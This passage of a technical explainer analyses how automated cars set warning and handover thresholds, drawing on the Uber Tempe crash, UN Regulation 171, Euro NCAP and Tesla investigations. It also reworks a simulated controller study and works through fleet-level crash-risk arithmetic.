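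Using separate thresholds to start and stop a warning keeps it from flickering. If the car warns whenever its forecast is above 25%, and the forecast hovers around that value, small sensor errors will switch the warning on and off. For example, if the car updates its forecast twice a second and each forecast has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the warning will switch on or off about once a second. The usual remedy, called hysteresis, is to start the warning at 25% but stop it only at a lower value. If the lower value is 19%, the warning typically lasts 22 seconds before a random error ends it, and if it is 13%, the warning lasts for hours. But with a lower limit of 13%, the warning also stays on when the danger has fallen to 15%. Engineers therefore want the smallest gap that covers the noise, and smoothing the forecast slightly lets them make the gap smaller.

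Escalating warnings depend on how long the driver has failed to respond, rather than on a probability. The car starts with a mild signal and strengthens it until the driver responds. An attentive driver rarely hears the loud alarm because she has already responded to the mild one. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant in which voice alerts became more urgent the further a driver's decision strayed from the best one. The alerts improved decisions but required some extra mental effort, and only eight people took part.

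The threshold can also depend on the driver's state. An attentive driver would notice most hazards anyway, so a warning prevents little harm. If *M* is 4 for an attentive driver and 50 for a distracted one, and *F* is 1 for both, the car should warn the attentive driver at a 20% chance of danger and the distracted driver at 2%. This spares attentive drivers most of the false alarms. But as with adaptive time budgets, the car may mistake a distracted driver for an attentive one. It then won't warn the distracted driver, who needs the warning most, until the forecast chance of danger reaches 20%, ten times the threshold it should have used.

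### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. For the next four seconds, the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her steady movement across the road. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians outside crossings. The software did not identify a collision as imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

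The car then held back its planned braking for one second, as designed, to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that were not there. If hard braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

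A delay like this has the same effect as a higher threshold, since it suppresses any alarm that does not last a full second. In Tempe it mattered less than the four seconds lost to misclassification, though its effect is hard to calculate exactly. When the one-second delay began, the car was travelling at about 43 mph (69 km/h) and was some 23 metres from Herzberg. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 26 metres to stop, so immediate hard braking would not have prevented the collision. By rough arithmetic, it would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to between 25 and 40 km/h, depending on how fast the brakes responded.

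The design also applied the same delay to hard braking and to warning the operator. There was a case for checking before braking, because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. But a needless beep does almost no harm when the driver is a paid test operator, so the car could have beeped as soon as anything unidentified appeared near its path.

Uber relied on the operator to take any action that the system suppressed. She was looking down at a mobile phone for most of the final seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The car had a camera facing her, but no system used it to warn her when she looked away.

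### How long a driver may look away under UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers level 2 systems, contains the most detailed public rules on driver warnings for supervised cars on sale. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the body that writes vehicle regulations for Europe, Japan and many other countries.

The system must monitor the driver's hands and eyes separately. The hands count as disengaged as soon as they leave the wheel. The driver counts as visually disengaged when their gaze, or in some cases their head, points away from every area relevant to the driving task. Manufacturers define these areas, but under the original text they cannot include the dashboard. The latest permitted times above 10 km/h are listed below.

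| Eyes away from the road | Hands off the wheel | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the eyes are on the road | Ask the driver to look at the road or hold the wheel |
| 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 s | – | Tell the driver to take over the steering immediately |
| 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s | Begin to bring itself to a safe stop |

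Manufacturers may warn sooner or skip stages. If a driver lets the car come to a stop more than once in a trip, the system must not switch on again until the car is restarted.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 180 metres in the five seconds before the first request to look up, and 650 metres in the 18 seconds before it has to begin stopping. The assistance keeps steering and braking in the meantime, so the driver's inattention is less dangerous than it would be in an ordinary car. But while the driver looks away, nobody is watching for the hazards that the assistance misses.

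The timer can also miss a driver who looks away most of the time, because a driver counts as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. Somebody who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds would have their eyes off the road 96% of the time without reaching the five-second limit. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances, for example by requiring a longer look at the road, but it sets no limit on their total. A camera also cannot tell whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it, as the regulation's introduction states.

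For design limits, the text gives principles rather than specific warning times. The car must notify the driver "with appropriate lead time" when it is approaching a limit, and immediately when it has passed one. Manufacturers must prevent the system from switching rapidly between active and stand-by, which in practice means some form of hysteresis. If the car cannot detect one of its limits, the manufacturer must document this and convince the approval authority that it is safe anyway.

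Since then, the amendments have moved towards fewer requests to hold the wheel. A first series, in force since September 2025, allows some systems to start manoeuvres themselves and to skip hands-on requests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *UN R171* (2024). The responsible UN committee adopted a second series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It permits manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel elsewhere.

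A further supplement to the first series would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. The UN working party on automated vehicles sent it forward for a vote in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises the draft. Before allowing hands-off driving, the car would have to confirm the type of road for at least 500 metres or 30 seconds. It would also have to tell the driver to put their hands back on the wheel at least seven seconds before such a road ends. Making the hands-off state harder to enter than to leave prevents repeated requests where the type of road is uncertain. The car could not start a manoeuvre if the driver had been disengaged for more than two seconds, a stricter limit than the five seconds for an ordinary warning. A look at the dashboard would apparently count as attention for up to three seconds.

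The evidence behind these relaxations is thin. In minutes included in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions are safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that each series adds uses and does not correct safety faults, which did not answer the question, and the chair of the working party invited delegations to send safety data. Norway's representative feared that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car would bring supervised systems too close to automated ones. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, raises a similar objection in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), arguing that drivers watch less closely as the car does more, and that looking towards the road does not show that a driver is ready to act. Parasuraman and colleagues'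 experiment supports the first point, and the regulation accepts the second.

### Stricter timers in Europe, fewer rules in the United States

Since July 2026, European law has also required a distraction warning in all new cars, whether or not any automation is on. The car must warn drivers who look down for six seconds at 20 to 50 km/h, or for 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. Before the warning, the car travels 83 metres at 50 km/h and 126 metres at 130 km/h, the upper limits of the two ranges, so the shorter time does not fully make up for the higher speed. UN versions of the rules on distraction and drowsiness warnings were on the agenda for March 2026, according to a notice on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database.

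Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars, is stricter in some respects. It cannot forbid a car, but manufacturers care about the stars. Its 2026 scheme builds on definitions that it introduced in 2023:

- A single look away from the road counts as distraction after about three seconds.
- Repeated short glances count once they add up to ten seconds within any 30. This would catch the driver who looks up for 0.2 seconds at a time.
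- Drivers count as unresponsive if they do not look back within three seconds of a warning, or if their eyes stay closed for six seconds.

The 2026 scheme gives more credit for continuous tracking of the eyes and head. It also rewards cars that make collision warnings or braking more sensitive when the driver is distracted, and cars that stop safely when the driver is unresponsive. A three-second limit will produce more false alarms than a five-second one, for instance when a driver checks a side road. The rating gives manufacturers little reason to count false alarms.

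The United States leaves most of this to manufacturers, who certify their own cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. Its voluntary 2013 guidelines for screen design recommend that drivers be able to operate built-in screens with glances of no more than two seconds each and twelve seconds in total. The two-second limit reflects research on manual driving by Klauer and colleagues (2006), who found that looking away for longer at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

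A manufacturer in the United States can sell a system with a far longer timer than Regulation 171 allows, and the regulator intervenes only after crashes give it reason to. Private ratings fill part of this gap. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including how they monitor and warn the driver, and found eleven poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

### Tesla's driver-engagement controls

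NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a supervised system, in 2021 because cars using it had run into parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently contributed. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver's engagement were too weak for a system that let people use it so freely.

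These figures show that drivers had often looked away long enough to miss something obvious, and that the car's warnings had not regained their attention. The rate of such crashes cannot be calculated from them, because they leave out the distance driven and the many times a warning worked.

Tesla recalled 2.03 million vehicles in December 2023. A software update made the driver warnings more prominent, added checks when the driver switched on the steering assistance, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly ignored the warnings. Within months, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was enough. It cited 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

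Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is limited by its dependence on cameras, which sun glare, fog and dust can blind, so the software has to detect when visibility is too poor and alert the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of this function to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the agency was examining nine crashes in which the software had failed to alert drivers quickly. A recall could cover 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

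A lower threshold would trigger the warning earlier if the software detects the glare but allows too much of it before warning the driver. It would not help if the software fails to detect the glare, as happened with the trailer in Jiangxi.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. If it was, a car that followed Regulation 171's timetable and treated closed eyes as looking away would have begun to stop within 18 seconds after he fell asleep.

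Five weeks later, Tesla began releasing version 15 of the software. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list two changes to driver monitoring. The cameras can now follow the attention of more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses, which should reduce misses. The monitoring is also less strict in the profiles for faster driving, whereas European law allows drivers less time to look away at higher speeds. Tesla's change will reduce false alarms for drivers who choose those profiles, but their cars will travel farther during each second they look away.

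## How several thresholds act together in one simulated controller

The thresholds in a car depend on one another. A limit on the driver's distraction, for example, matters only once a forecast about the road has raised the possibility of a handover. Ríos Insua and colleagues built a controller with several such thresholds and ran it on a simulated road. Crashes and skids fell when they changed three of the thresholds together. That result alone does not show which one mattered, but much of the answer can be worked out from the tables in their paper.

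### The controller's loop

At every step, the software reads its sensors, forecasts the surroundings and the driver's state several steps ahead, and updates its planned path. It then makes five checks:

- whether the car is likely to leave its design domain
- whether the conditions that define the domain have changed unexpectedly
- whether the surroundings have changed unexpectedly
- whether the driver is likely to be in a bad state
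- whether the driver's behaviour, such as her blinking, has changed unexpectedly

Each check has one threshold for a standard warning and another for a critical warning, ten in total. While the automation drives, only the critical threshold for leaving the design domain can change the driving mode. Once the forecast passes that threshold, the software compares the expected utility of automated and manual driving over the next few steps. As in the roadworks example, the car then requests a handover if manual driving scores at least as well, and otherwise goes into emergency mode.

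In manual mode, the procedure reacts when the driver asks for automation. If the car is likely to stay inside its domain, the automation takes over. If it is likely to leave and manual driving scores higher, the car warns the driver and enters emergency mode if she ignores the warning. If it is likely to leave but automated driving scores higher, the car enters automated mode according to the paper's text, but emergency mode according to its algorithm.

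If the driver does not ask for automation, the algorithm leaves her in control, however distracted she seems. According to the text, the car should also go into emergency mode if she ignores warnings and conditions become too dangerous. The simulation adds a rule that the car takes back control whenever distraction becomes likely enough, and this rule matters a great deal.

### Checking the driver after a handover

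The paper also proposes scoring how well the driver does after each handover. The software compares the utility she achieved with the utility it had predicted for manual driving, and counts her as underperforming if she achieved less.

In the simpler version, the software estimates *q*, the probability that the driver underperforms. If it starts by treating all values of *q* as equally likely and she underperforms in three of four handovers, its mean estimate of *q* is 0.67, and the probability that *q* is at least one half is 81%. The software compares that probability with two more thresholds to decide whether to give a standard or critical warning that her driving is not good enough. The second version averages the size of her shortfall, and the car can enter emergency mode if she performs too badly.

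Counting how often a driver underperforms works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a driver gains 5 points on each stretch but has a 1% chance of a crash that loses her 100. Her forecast score is the expected value, 4. On 99 stretches out of 100 she scores 5 and beats that forecast, so she looks excellent by this count. The average shortfall includes the crash, but only after it has happened.

The estimate can also change the utility function, to make the car more cautious with weak drivers. For the simpler version, the paper suggests replacing the utility *u*, scaled from 0 to 1, with *u*<sup>1/*q*</sup>. The car then becomes more cautious as *q* rises, but it is less cautious than before the adjustment unless the driver always underperforms (*q* = 1). With *q* at 0.5, for example, the formula becomes *u*², which ranks a coin flip between the best and worst outcomes above a guaranteed outcome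 halfway between them, while the original function ranks the two equally. The formula for the second version, *u*<sup>1/(1+μ)</sup>, does make the car more cautious than the original when the average shortfall μ is above zero.

### A road of rocks and puddles

The simulated road is a single straight lane of equal cells. A clear cell is followed by a rock with probability 0.05, by a puddle with probability 0.05, and otherwise by another clear cell. A puddle is followed by another puddle with probability 0.4. A rock is always followed by a clear cell. In the long run, about 44 cells in 1,000 contain a rock and 74 contain a puddle.

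The automation can travel up to three cells per time step and sees rocks three cells ahead and puddles one cell ahead. The driver can travel up to four cells per step. When aware, she sees both rocks and puddles five cells ahead. When distracted, she sees rocks two cells ahead and doesn't see puddles at all. Her speed choices also take effect one step late, and she needs three steps instead of one to respond to a handover request. She tends to become distracted on clear road, and obstacles usually make her aware again.

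Each crash into a rock scores −100 and each skid −10. Crossing a cell at speed 1, 2, 3 or 4 scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5 respectively, and each cell driven by the automation scores another 0.1 as a reward for comfort. On clear road, manual driving at full speed scores 0.5 per cell and automated driving 0.4. Handing control to the driver for ten cells can therefore gain at most one point, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1% chance of a crash.

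The car does not know how often rocks and puddles occur. It starts by treating each kind of cell as equally likely and learns from what it passes. It does know the exact probabilities that govern the driver's attention and blinking. The authors used these thresholds in the main experiment:

- The car raises a road alarm if the chance of a puddle two or three cells ahead, or four or five cells ahead, exceeds 0.25, or if the chance of a rock four or five cells ahead exceeds 0.15.
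- After a road alarm, it compares the two modes over the next five cells and requests a handover if manual driving scores higher.
- It refuses to hand over if the probability that the driver is distracted exceeds 0.9. Between 0.5 and 0.9 it sounds a warning but hands over anyway.
- It takes control back when the probability of distraction passes 0.75, or after ten cells.

Under the paper's rules, the automation keeps driving after a refusal based on distraction. In the results section, the car stops when the automation simply scores higher than the driver, because the simulation has no emergency mode.

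In one sample trip, two puddles in a row cause the car to hand control to an aware driver. A few cells later she becomes distracted, and the car crosses another puddle at speed 4 and skids. The puddle had brought her attention back, but the car was still using the speed she had chosen while distracted.

### Fewer crashes with three new thresholds

The simulation covered 1,000 trips of 1,000 cells each. The automation drove most of the time, but more than half of the trips included at least one crash or skid. Every crash happened in manual mode with a distracted driver.

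They then ran a second experiment with these values:

| Threshold | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle alarm | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Rock alarm | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Taking control back from the driver | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Crashes and skids fell substantially, the car spent less time in manual mode, and total utility rose. The paper plots these results but gives no averages, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

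The description of the second experiment is also ambiguous. The authors made it a condition "that the driver maintain control once a MANUAL mode transition occurs". Read literally, this means the driver would keep control after a handover, which would increase manual driving. But manual driving decreased, and lowering the threshold for the car to take back control would have no purpose if the car never took it back. The authors probably meant that the driver had to stay more attentive to keep control.

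### Which threshold did the work

All three changes should reduce manual driving. The higher alarm thresholds should lead to fewer handovers, and the lower distraction threshold should end each period of manual driving sooner. But raising a threshold matters only if some forecasts fall between its old and new values, and almost none do once the car has learned the road.

If the next cell is a puddle, the second cell is a puddle with probability 0.4. If the second cell is clear, the third is a puddle with probability 0.05. So when the next cell is a puddle, the chance of at least one puddle in the second and third cells is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43. The other forecasts follow in the same way.

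| Forecast | Probability | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle two or three cells ahead, next cell a puddle | 0.43 | Alarm | Alarm |
| Puddle two or three cells ahead, next cell clear | 0.10 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Rock four or five cells ahead, road clear | 0.10 | No alarm | No alarm |

The chance of a puddle four or five cells ahead stays below 0.2, so it does not trigger an alarm either. The car also warns of every rock it can already see, whatever the thresholds. Both settings therefore raise the alarm in nearly the same places, just before a puddle.

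The settings do differ early in a trip. The car starts with a probability of one third for a rock and one third for a puddle, so alarms go off on clear road under both settings. If obstacles appear at their average rate, the false rock alarms stop after about ten cells with a threshold of 0.25 and after a few dozen with 0.15, a small part of a 1,000-cell trip. An unlucky run of puddles with clear cells behind them could also push the learned value of 0.43 below 0.30 for a while.

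The distraction threshold affects every handover. On a clear road, without blink evidence, the estimated chance of distraction passes 0.5 after five cells but never passes 0.75. Blinks widen the difference between the two thresholds, because one reading of three blinks can be enough to pass 0.5, while passing 0.75 takes two such readings.

Suppose the driver is known to be aware and the car hands over to her on a clear road. She either becomes distracted in the first cell and stays that way, or stays aware. The paper's probabilities imply these chances that the car takes control back within two cells:

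| Threshold | Distracted driver | Aware driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 49% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 91% | 19% |

The lower distraction threshold catches almost twice as many distracted drivers but also interrupts far more attentive ones. In this simulation, the penalty for interrupting an attentive driver is about a tenth of a point per cell, which is trivial compared with the penalty for a crash. The distraction threshold therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement, although only a new experiment could confirm it. The code is public, and four sets of runs would be enough: the old and new alarm thresholds, each combined with the old and new distraction threshold.

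### When manual driving is worthwhile on this road

The same tables can be used to work out when the car should let the driver keep control. For a car on a clear cell, the next table shows how much manual driving gains or loses in the following cell compared with automated driving. It assumes that a driver who is still distracted when she reaches a rock always hits it.

| Next cell | Probability | Driver aware now | Driver distracted now |
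|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Rock | 0.05 | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| Puddle | 0.05 | −0.3 | −2.2 |
| Average | | +0.07 | −0.28 |

Manual driving breaks even when the probability of distraction is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.28), or 20%. Both tested thresholds for taking control back are far above this, so it makes sense that the lower one did better. The 20% figure depends on the assumption about rocks, and a longer look ahead would lower it because an aware driver tends to become distracted later.

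Road alarms go off mainly when the next cell is a puddle. As the puddle row shows, manual driving is worse there even if the driver is aware, because she slows to speed 1, while the automation crosses at speed 2 and earns its comfort bonus. By the paper's rules, the automation can always slow down for a puddle and stop for a rock in time, so it doesn't need the driver. If it drove the whole way, it would average about 380 points per 1,000 cells, with no crashes or skids.

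The controller still sometimes chooses the driver, probably because its five-cell comparison underrates the automation, though the paper does not spell out that comparison. The software scores the automation on speeds planned now, when the automation can detect only the nearest puddle. But the automation will detect each later puddle before reaching it and can然 choose a new speed then. An aware driver already sees all five cells, so uncertainty lowers her score less.

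Handovers exist because automation on real roads meets situations it cannot handle. The simulation contains no such situations, so it can show the harm of handing over to a distracted driver but not of failing to hand over. Its results will therefore favour any threshold that reduces manual driving.

### Why more puddles first lowered utility and then raised it

A third experiment raised the chance that a puddle follows a clear cell from 0.1 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, with 100 trips at each value. Average utility fell at first, then rose once puddles were very common.

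The paper attributes the fall to the growing number of handovers, which more often put a distracted driver in control. It attributes the rise to the car detecting driver underperformance more often and therefore refusing to hand over. But the paper states elsewhere that the simulation leaves out the performance check, so the car had no record of underperformance to act on. The plots do show that the car refused more handovers, but there must be another reason for it.

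The fixed alarm threshold probably explains part of the fall. With a puddle chance of 0.1, the chance of at least one puddle two or three cells ahead is 0.19 on clear road, below the threshold of 0.25. With a puddle chance of 0.2, it is 0.35, so the alarm goes off at almost every cell instead of only occasionally, provided that the extra puddles replace clear cells. If the software tests each of the two cells separately, this change happens at a puddle chance between 0.2 and 0.3.

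After that, more puddles cannot add many alarms, and two other effects matter more. First, puddles keep drivers attentive. According to the paper's tables, a driver is distracted about half the time on the original road but only about one seventh of the time when the puddle chance is 0.6. Second, nearly half of all cells are then puddles, where the automation scores better. Once the puddle chance exceeds about 0.3, even a driver who never became distracted would score lower than the automation, so the controller should reject more handovers when it compares the two. Both effects would raise utility, but the paper doesn't report enough to separate them.

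### Handing over to a driver who is probably distracted

Ríos Insua and colleagues attribute the crashes in their main experiment to human error because the automation caused none of them. But the controller had handed control to those drivers. Its rules allow a handover even when the probability that the driver is distracted is as high as 90%. That limit makes sense only if wrongly refusing an aware driver is nine times as bad as handing over to a distracted one. With the utilities used in the same simulation, the break-even point is 20%, which means that handing over to a distracted driver is about four times as bad as wrongly refusing an aware one.

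The comparison of expected utilities already accounts for the driver's likely state, so it should reject many bad handovers before the 90% limit applies. The limit matters when the comparison is wrong, for example because it underrates the automation, but at 90% it offers little protection against such an error.

The limits for giving and taking back control also conflict. At an 80% chance of distraction, the car hands control to the driver because 80% is below the 90% limit, then takes it back one cell later because 80% is above the 75% limit. In the second experiment, the range in which this can happen widens from 75–90% to 50–90%. A distracted driver needs three time steps to respond to the request to take over, so the car may withdraw it before she touches the wheel. Hysteresis would prevent this switching, but it needs the limits in the opposite order, so that the car hands over only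 below a low limit, say 30%, and takes control back above a higher one, say 50%.

The paper proposes choosing between a distracted driver and automation near its limits by maximising expected utility. That works if the utility function includes all relevant harms and the car can estimate how both would perform. It leaves open who is liable for the result, as the paper acknowledges. Another design avoids some of this dilemma by using automation when the driver looks away. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested this with 31 people in a simulated vehicle at a fixed speed, using an eye tracker to determine whether the person or the automation steered. But this helps only where the automation can still drive, and a level 3 car requests a handover because it may soon be unable to.

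### What the simulated driver leaves out

The simulated driver does not react to warnings. Her attention depends only on its previous state and on the obstacles ahead, so the simulation leaves out both the way a warning can make a driver look up and the way repeated false alarms can make her ignore later ones. It therefore can't be used to decide where to set the warning thresholds, even though these make up most of the thresholds in the full controller.

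A real driver's reactions would also change the evidence the car uses to judge her. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, gives the example of a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. She glances at the road and says she is ready. The glance may mean that she understands the situation, or only that she did as she was told. If the car lowers its estimate of distraction because of that glance, a more sensitive warning threshold will lead to more warnings, more glances and therefore more handovers, even if drivers are no better prepared.

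The simulated car also has the exact relationship between attention and blinking. A real car would have to estimate it, and errors in the estimate would make any distraction threshold less effective.

Finally, the paper mixes time with distance. It defines speed as cells per time step, but the simulation updates the driver's attention and counts her blinks once per cell. A car at speed 1 takes four times as long to cross ten cells as a car at speed 4, yet its driver has the same number of chances to become distracted. The ten-cell limit on manual driving also can't be converted into seconds without knowing the speed. The values of 0.5 and 0.75 are therefore no use for a real car, but the conflict between the two limits would arise in any controller with the same rules.

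Replacing the two-state driver with a more realistic model would let the simulation distinguish a driver who reacts late from one who reacts promptly but badly. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes such a model, in which a driver with limited attention just after a takeover chooses steering and speed 50 times a second from incomplete observations.

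### Searching for better values

The simplest way to optimise the thresholds is a grid search, which simulates every combination of a few values for each threshold. Jamson and colleagues describe an imagined regulator who tries out utility weights in much the same way. Ten values for each of four thresholds give 10,000 combinations, or ten million trips at 1,000 trips per combination. A computer can manage that many trips on a simulated road made of cells, but it would be impossible to run them with people in a driving simulator.

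Rare crashes also make the comparison noisy. If trips average one crash each and crashes are independent, the crashes alone give a trip's score a standard deviation of 100. With 1,000 trips per setting, the difference in average score between two settings is then uncertain by about 4.5 points, as much as the speed gain from 45 cells of manual driving. Testing all settings on the same simulated roads would reduce this noise, as would concentrating the search on promising regions. The version that Ríos Insua and colleagues published in *Transportation Science* in 2022 cites works on two methods for such a search, mesh adaptive direct search and response surface methodology.

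Reinforcement learning, which the authors recommend, can also learn by trial and error which mode to use in each situation. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) applies it to switching control between people and machines, and tests it on simulated obstacle avoidance. The method balances driving quality against the amount of human control and the number of switches. As it learns, its average loss relative to the best switching policy approaches zero. The penalty on switches would discourage handovers that the car reverses one cell later.

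Partially observable decision models also account for things the car cannot observe directly, such as the driver's attention. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) describes the solution as a policy that maps a belief to the action with the highest expected total reward. With two driver states, the belief about the driver is a single probability, and the 20% break-even point comes from a one-step version of this calculation. That threshold follows from the rewards and probabilities, so nobody has to choose it. A full solution would also account for what the automation will observe later, and would show whether it is worth taking a second to sound a chime and see if the driver responds.

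Optimisation would exploit the simulation's errors. A policy free to choose the mode at every cell would learn to let an alert driver speed along clear road, then take control back before each puddle. This would score best in the simulation, but handovers are meant to give the driver control when the automation can't handle the conditions.

Even a sound optimiser may improve little on a controller that never switches. *Flip-Team* (2026) reports that, on a simulated lane-keeping task, the best switching policy reduces the worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with always leaving the automation in control. Always leaving the person in control reduces it by 17.64%, so switching adds only about one percentage point. The benefit should be larger where the person is better in some situations and the automation in others.

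The paper also proposes optimising thresholds jointly for automated and human-driven vehicles that share the road. One car's change of mode can cause others, as *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic* (2025) assumes in its model of drivers who use adaptive cruise control. If each handover caused, on average, 0.2 more in the cars behind, 100 original handovers would lead to 125 in total. Optimising thresholds for one car at a time would leave out the extra 25. Feng suggests a comparable test for the interaction between car and driver. Researchers would choose warnings and driving actions together and compare the result with separately designed ones under the same time budget. They would count needless interruptions, missed chances to prepare the driver, and failures after a confident but wrong judgement that the driver was ready.

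On real roads, weak forecasts limit what any threshold can achieve. *BATON* (2026) uses recordings of everyday driving to test how well models predict that a driver is about to take over. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per hour, the best model caught 28% of takeovers. Optimising the threshold could change how many false alarms come with each extra detection, but catching more takeovers at the same false-alarm rate would require a better forecast.

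The way false alarms are counted can change whether an optimiser accepts a threshold. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5% per short interval and measured 5.3% on new data. The same alarms gave a rate of 10.0% over longer windows of several intervals, because one false alarm is enough to count the whole window as a false alarm. An optimiser with a 6% limit on false alarms would therefore accept this threshold if the limit applied to short intervals, but not if it applied to the longer windows. The threshold caught 57% of the 308 occasions on which drivers switched the automation off.

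## Adding up the risk over a fleet and deciding how much is acceptable

Miss rates and false-alarm rates describe how a system performs on each decision. The number of people harmed also depends on how often the system makes those decisions and on the consequences of each kind of error. Across a large fleet, even rare outcomes add up to a predictable number of crashes, and somebody has to decide whether that number is acceptable.

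### From a threshold to a crash rate

A handover system can contribute to a crash in two ways. The car may fail to request a handover that it needed, or the handover itself may go wrong, whether or not there was a reason for it. Together they give

crashes per hour = (needed handovers per hour × miss rate × chance of a crash after a miss) + (all handovers per hour × chance of a crash after a handover).

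Suppose a car needs its driver once in 1,000 hours of automated driving, 20% of misses lead to a crash, and 1 in 10,000 handovers does. The table below shows three possible thresholds, with invented error rates. The last three columns give crashes per 100 million hours.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False handovers per 1,000 h | Crashes after misses | Crashes after handovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
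| Low | 0.1% | 100 | 20 | 1,010 | 1,030 |
| Middle | 1% | 5 | 200 | 60 | 260 |
| High | 10% | 0.5 | 2,000 | 14 | 2,014 |

In the middle row, there are 0.01 misses per 1,000 hours, which cause 0.002 crashes. The 0.99 correct handovers and 5 false ones in the same period cause another 0.0006. The total is 0.0026 crashes per 1,000 hours, or 260 per 100 million hours.

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 50 false handovers for each miss it prevents, while lowering it from middle to low adds more than 10,000. A miss is about 2,000 times as likely to end in a crash as a handover is, so only the first step reduces the expected number of crashes. The cost formula gives the same answer when it counts only crashes.

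The result depends heavily on how often a handover leads to a crash, which is also the hardest figure to obtain because so few level 3 cars are on the road. If only 1 handover in 100,000 led to a crash, the low threshold would be the best of the three, with about 120 crashes compared with 210 for the middle one. The two thresholds would lead to the same number of crashes at a rate of roughly 1 in 53,000. Engineers need to know whether their car's rate is above or below that figure to decide whether it should ask for help more or less often.

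### What the total hides

Crashes differ in severity. Suppose 2% of crashes after a miss kill somebody, because the car runs into something at speed, while 0.2% of crashes after a handover do. Deaths per 100 million hours then come to 2.4 at the low threshold, 4.1 at the middle one and 40 at the high one. By this measure the low threshold is now the best, although it causes four times as many crashes as the middle one.

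Adding up deaths, injuries and delay requires a weight for each, and engineers sometimes set these weights in passing. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) reproduces a table from a Google patent about a car stuck behind a lorry that hides the traffic light.

Each penalty in the table is the size of a bad outcome multiplied by its probability. A collision with an oncoming vehicle scores 20,000 and has a 0.01% chance, which gives a penalty of 2. Spoiling a planned right turn scores 50 and is certain, which gives a penalty of 50. These scores make a collision 400 times as bad as a spoiled turn. The numbers are only an example, but few people would accept that ratio.

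An average also hides the worst outcomes. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks possible paths for an automated car by their expected harm, their worst case and two measures of the tail of bad outcomes. The ranking changes with the measure and the limit set on it, and the paper concludes that no path is best under every measure. For example, if a path has a 0.05% chance of a collision, a worst-case measure treats it as a collision, while a measure that disregards the worst 0.1% of outcomes treats it as harmless.

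Some harm involves no crash. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, lists injuries to passengers from hard braking among the hazards of automated vehicles, along with medical emergencies and assaults on board. A car that often makes emergency stops could have few crashes but a high rate of braking injuries.

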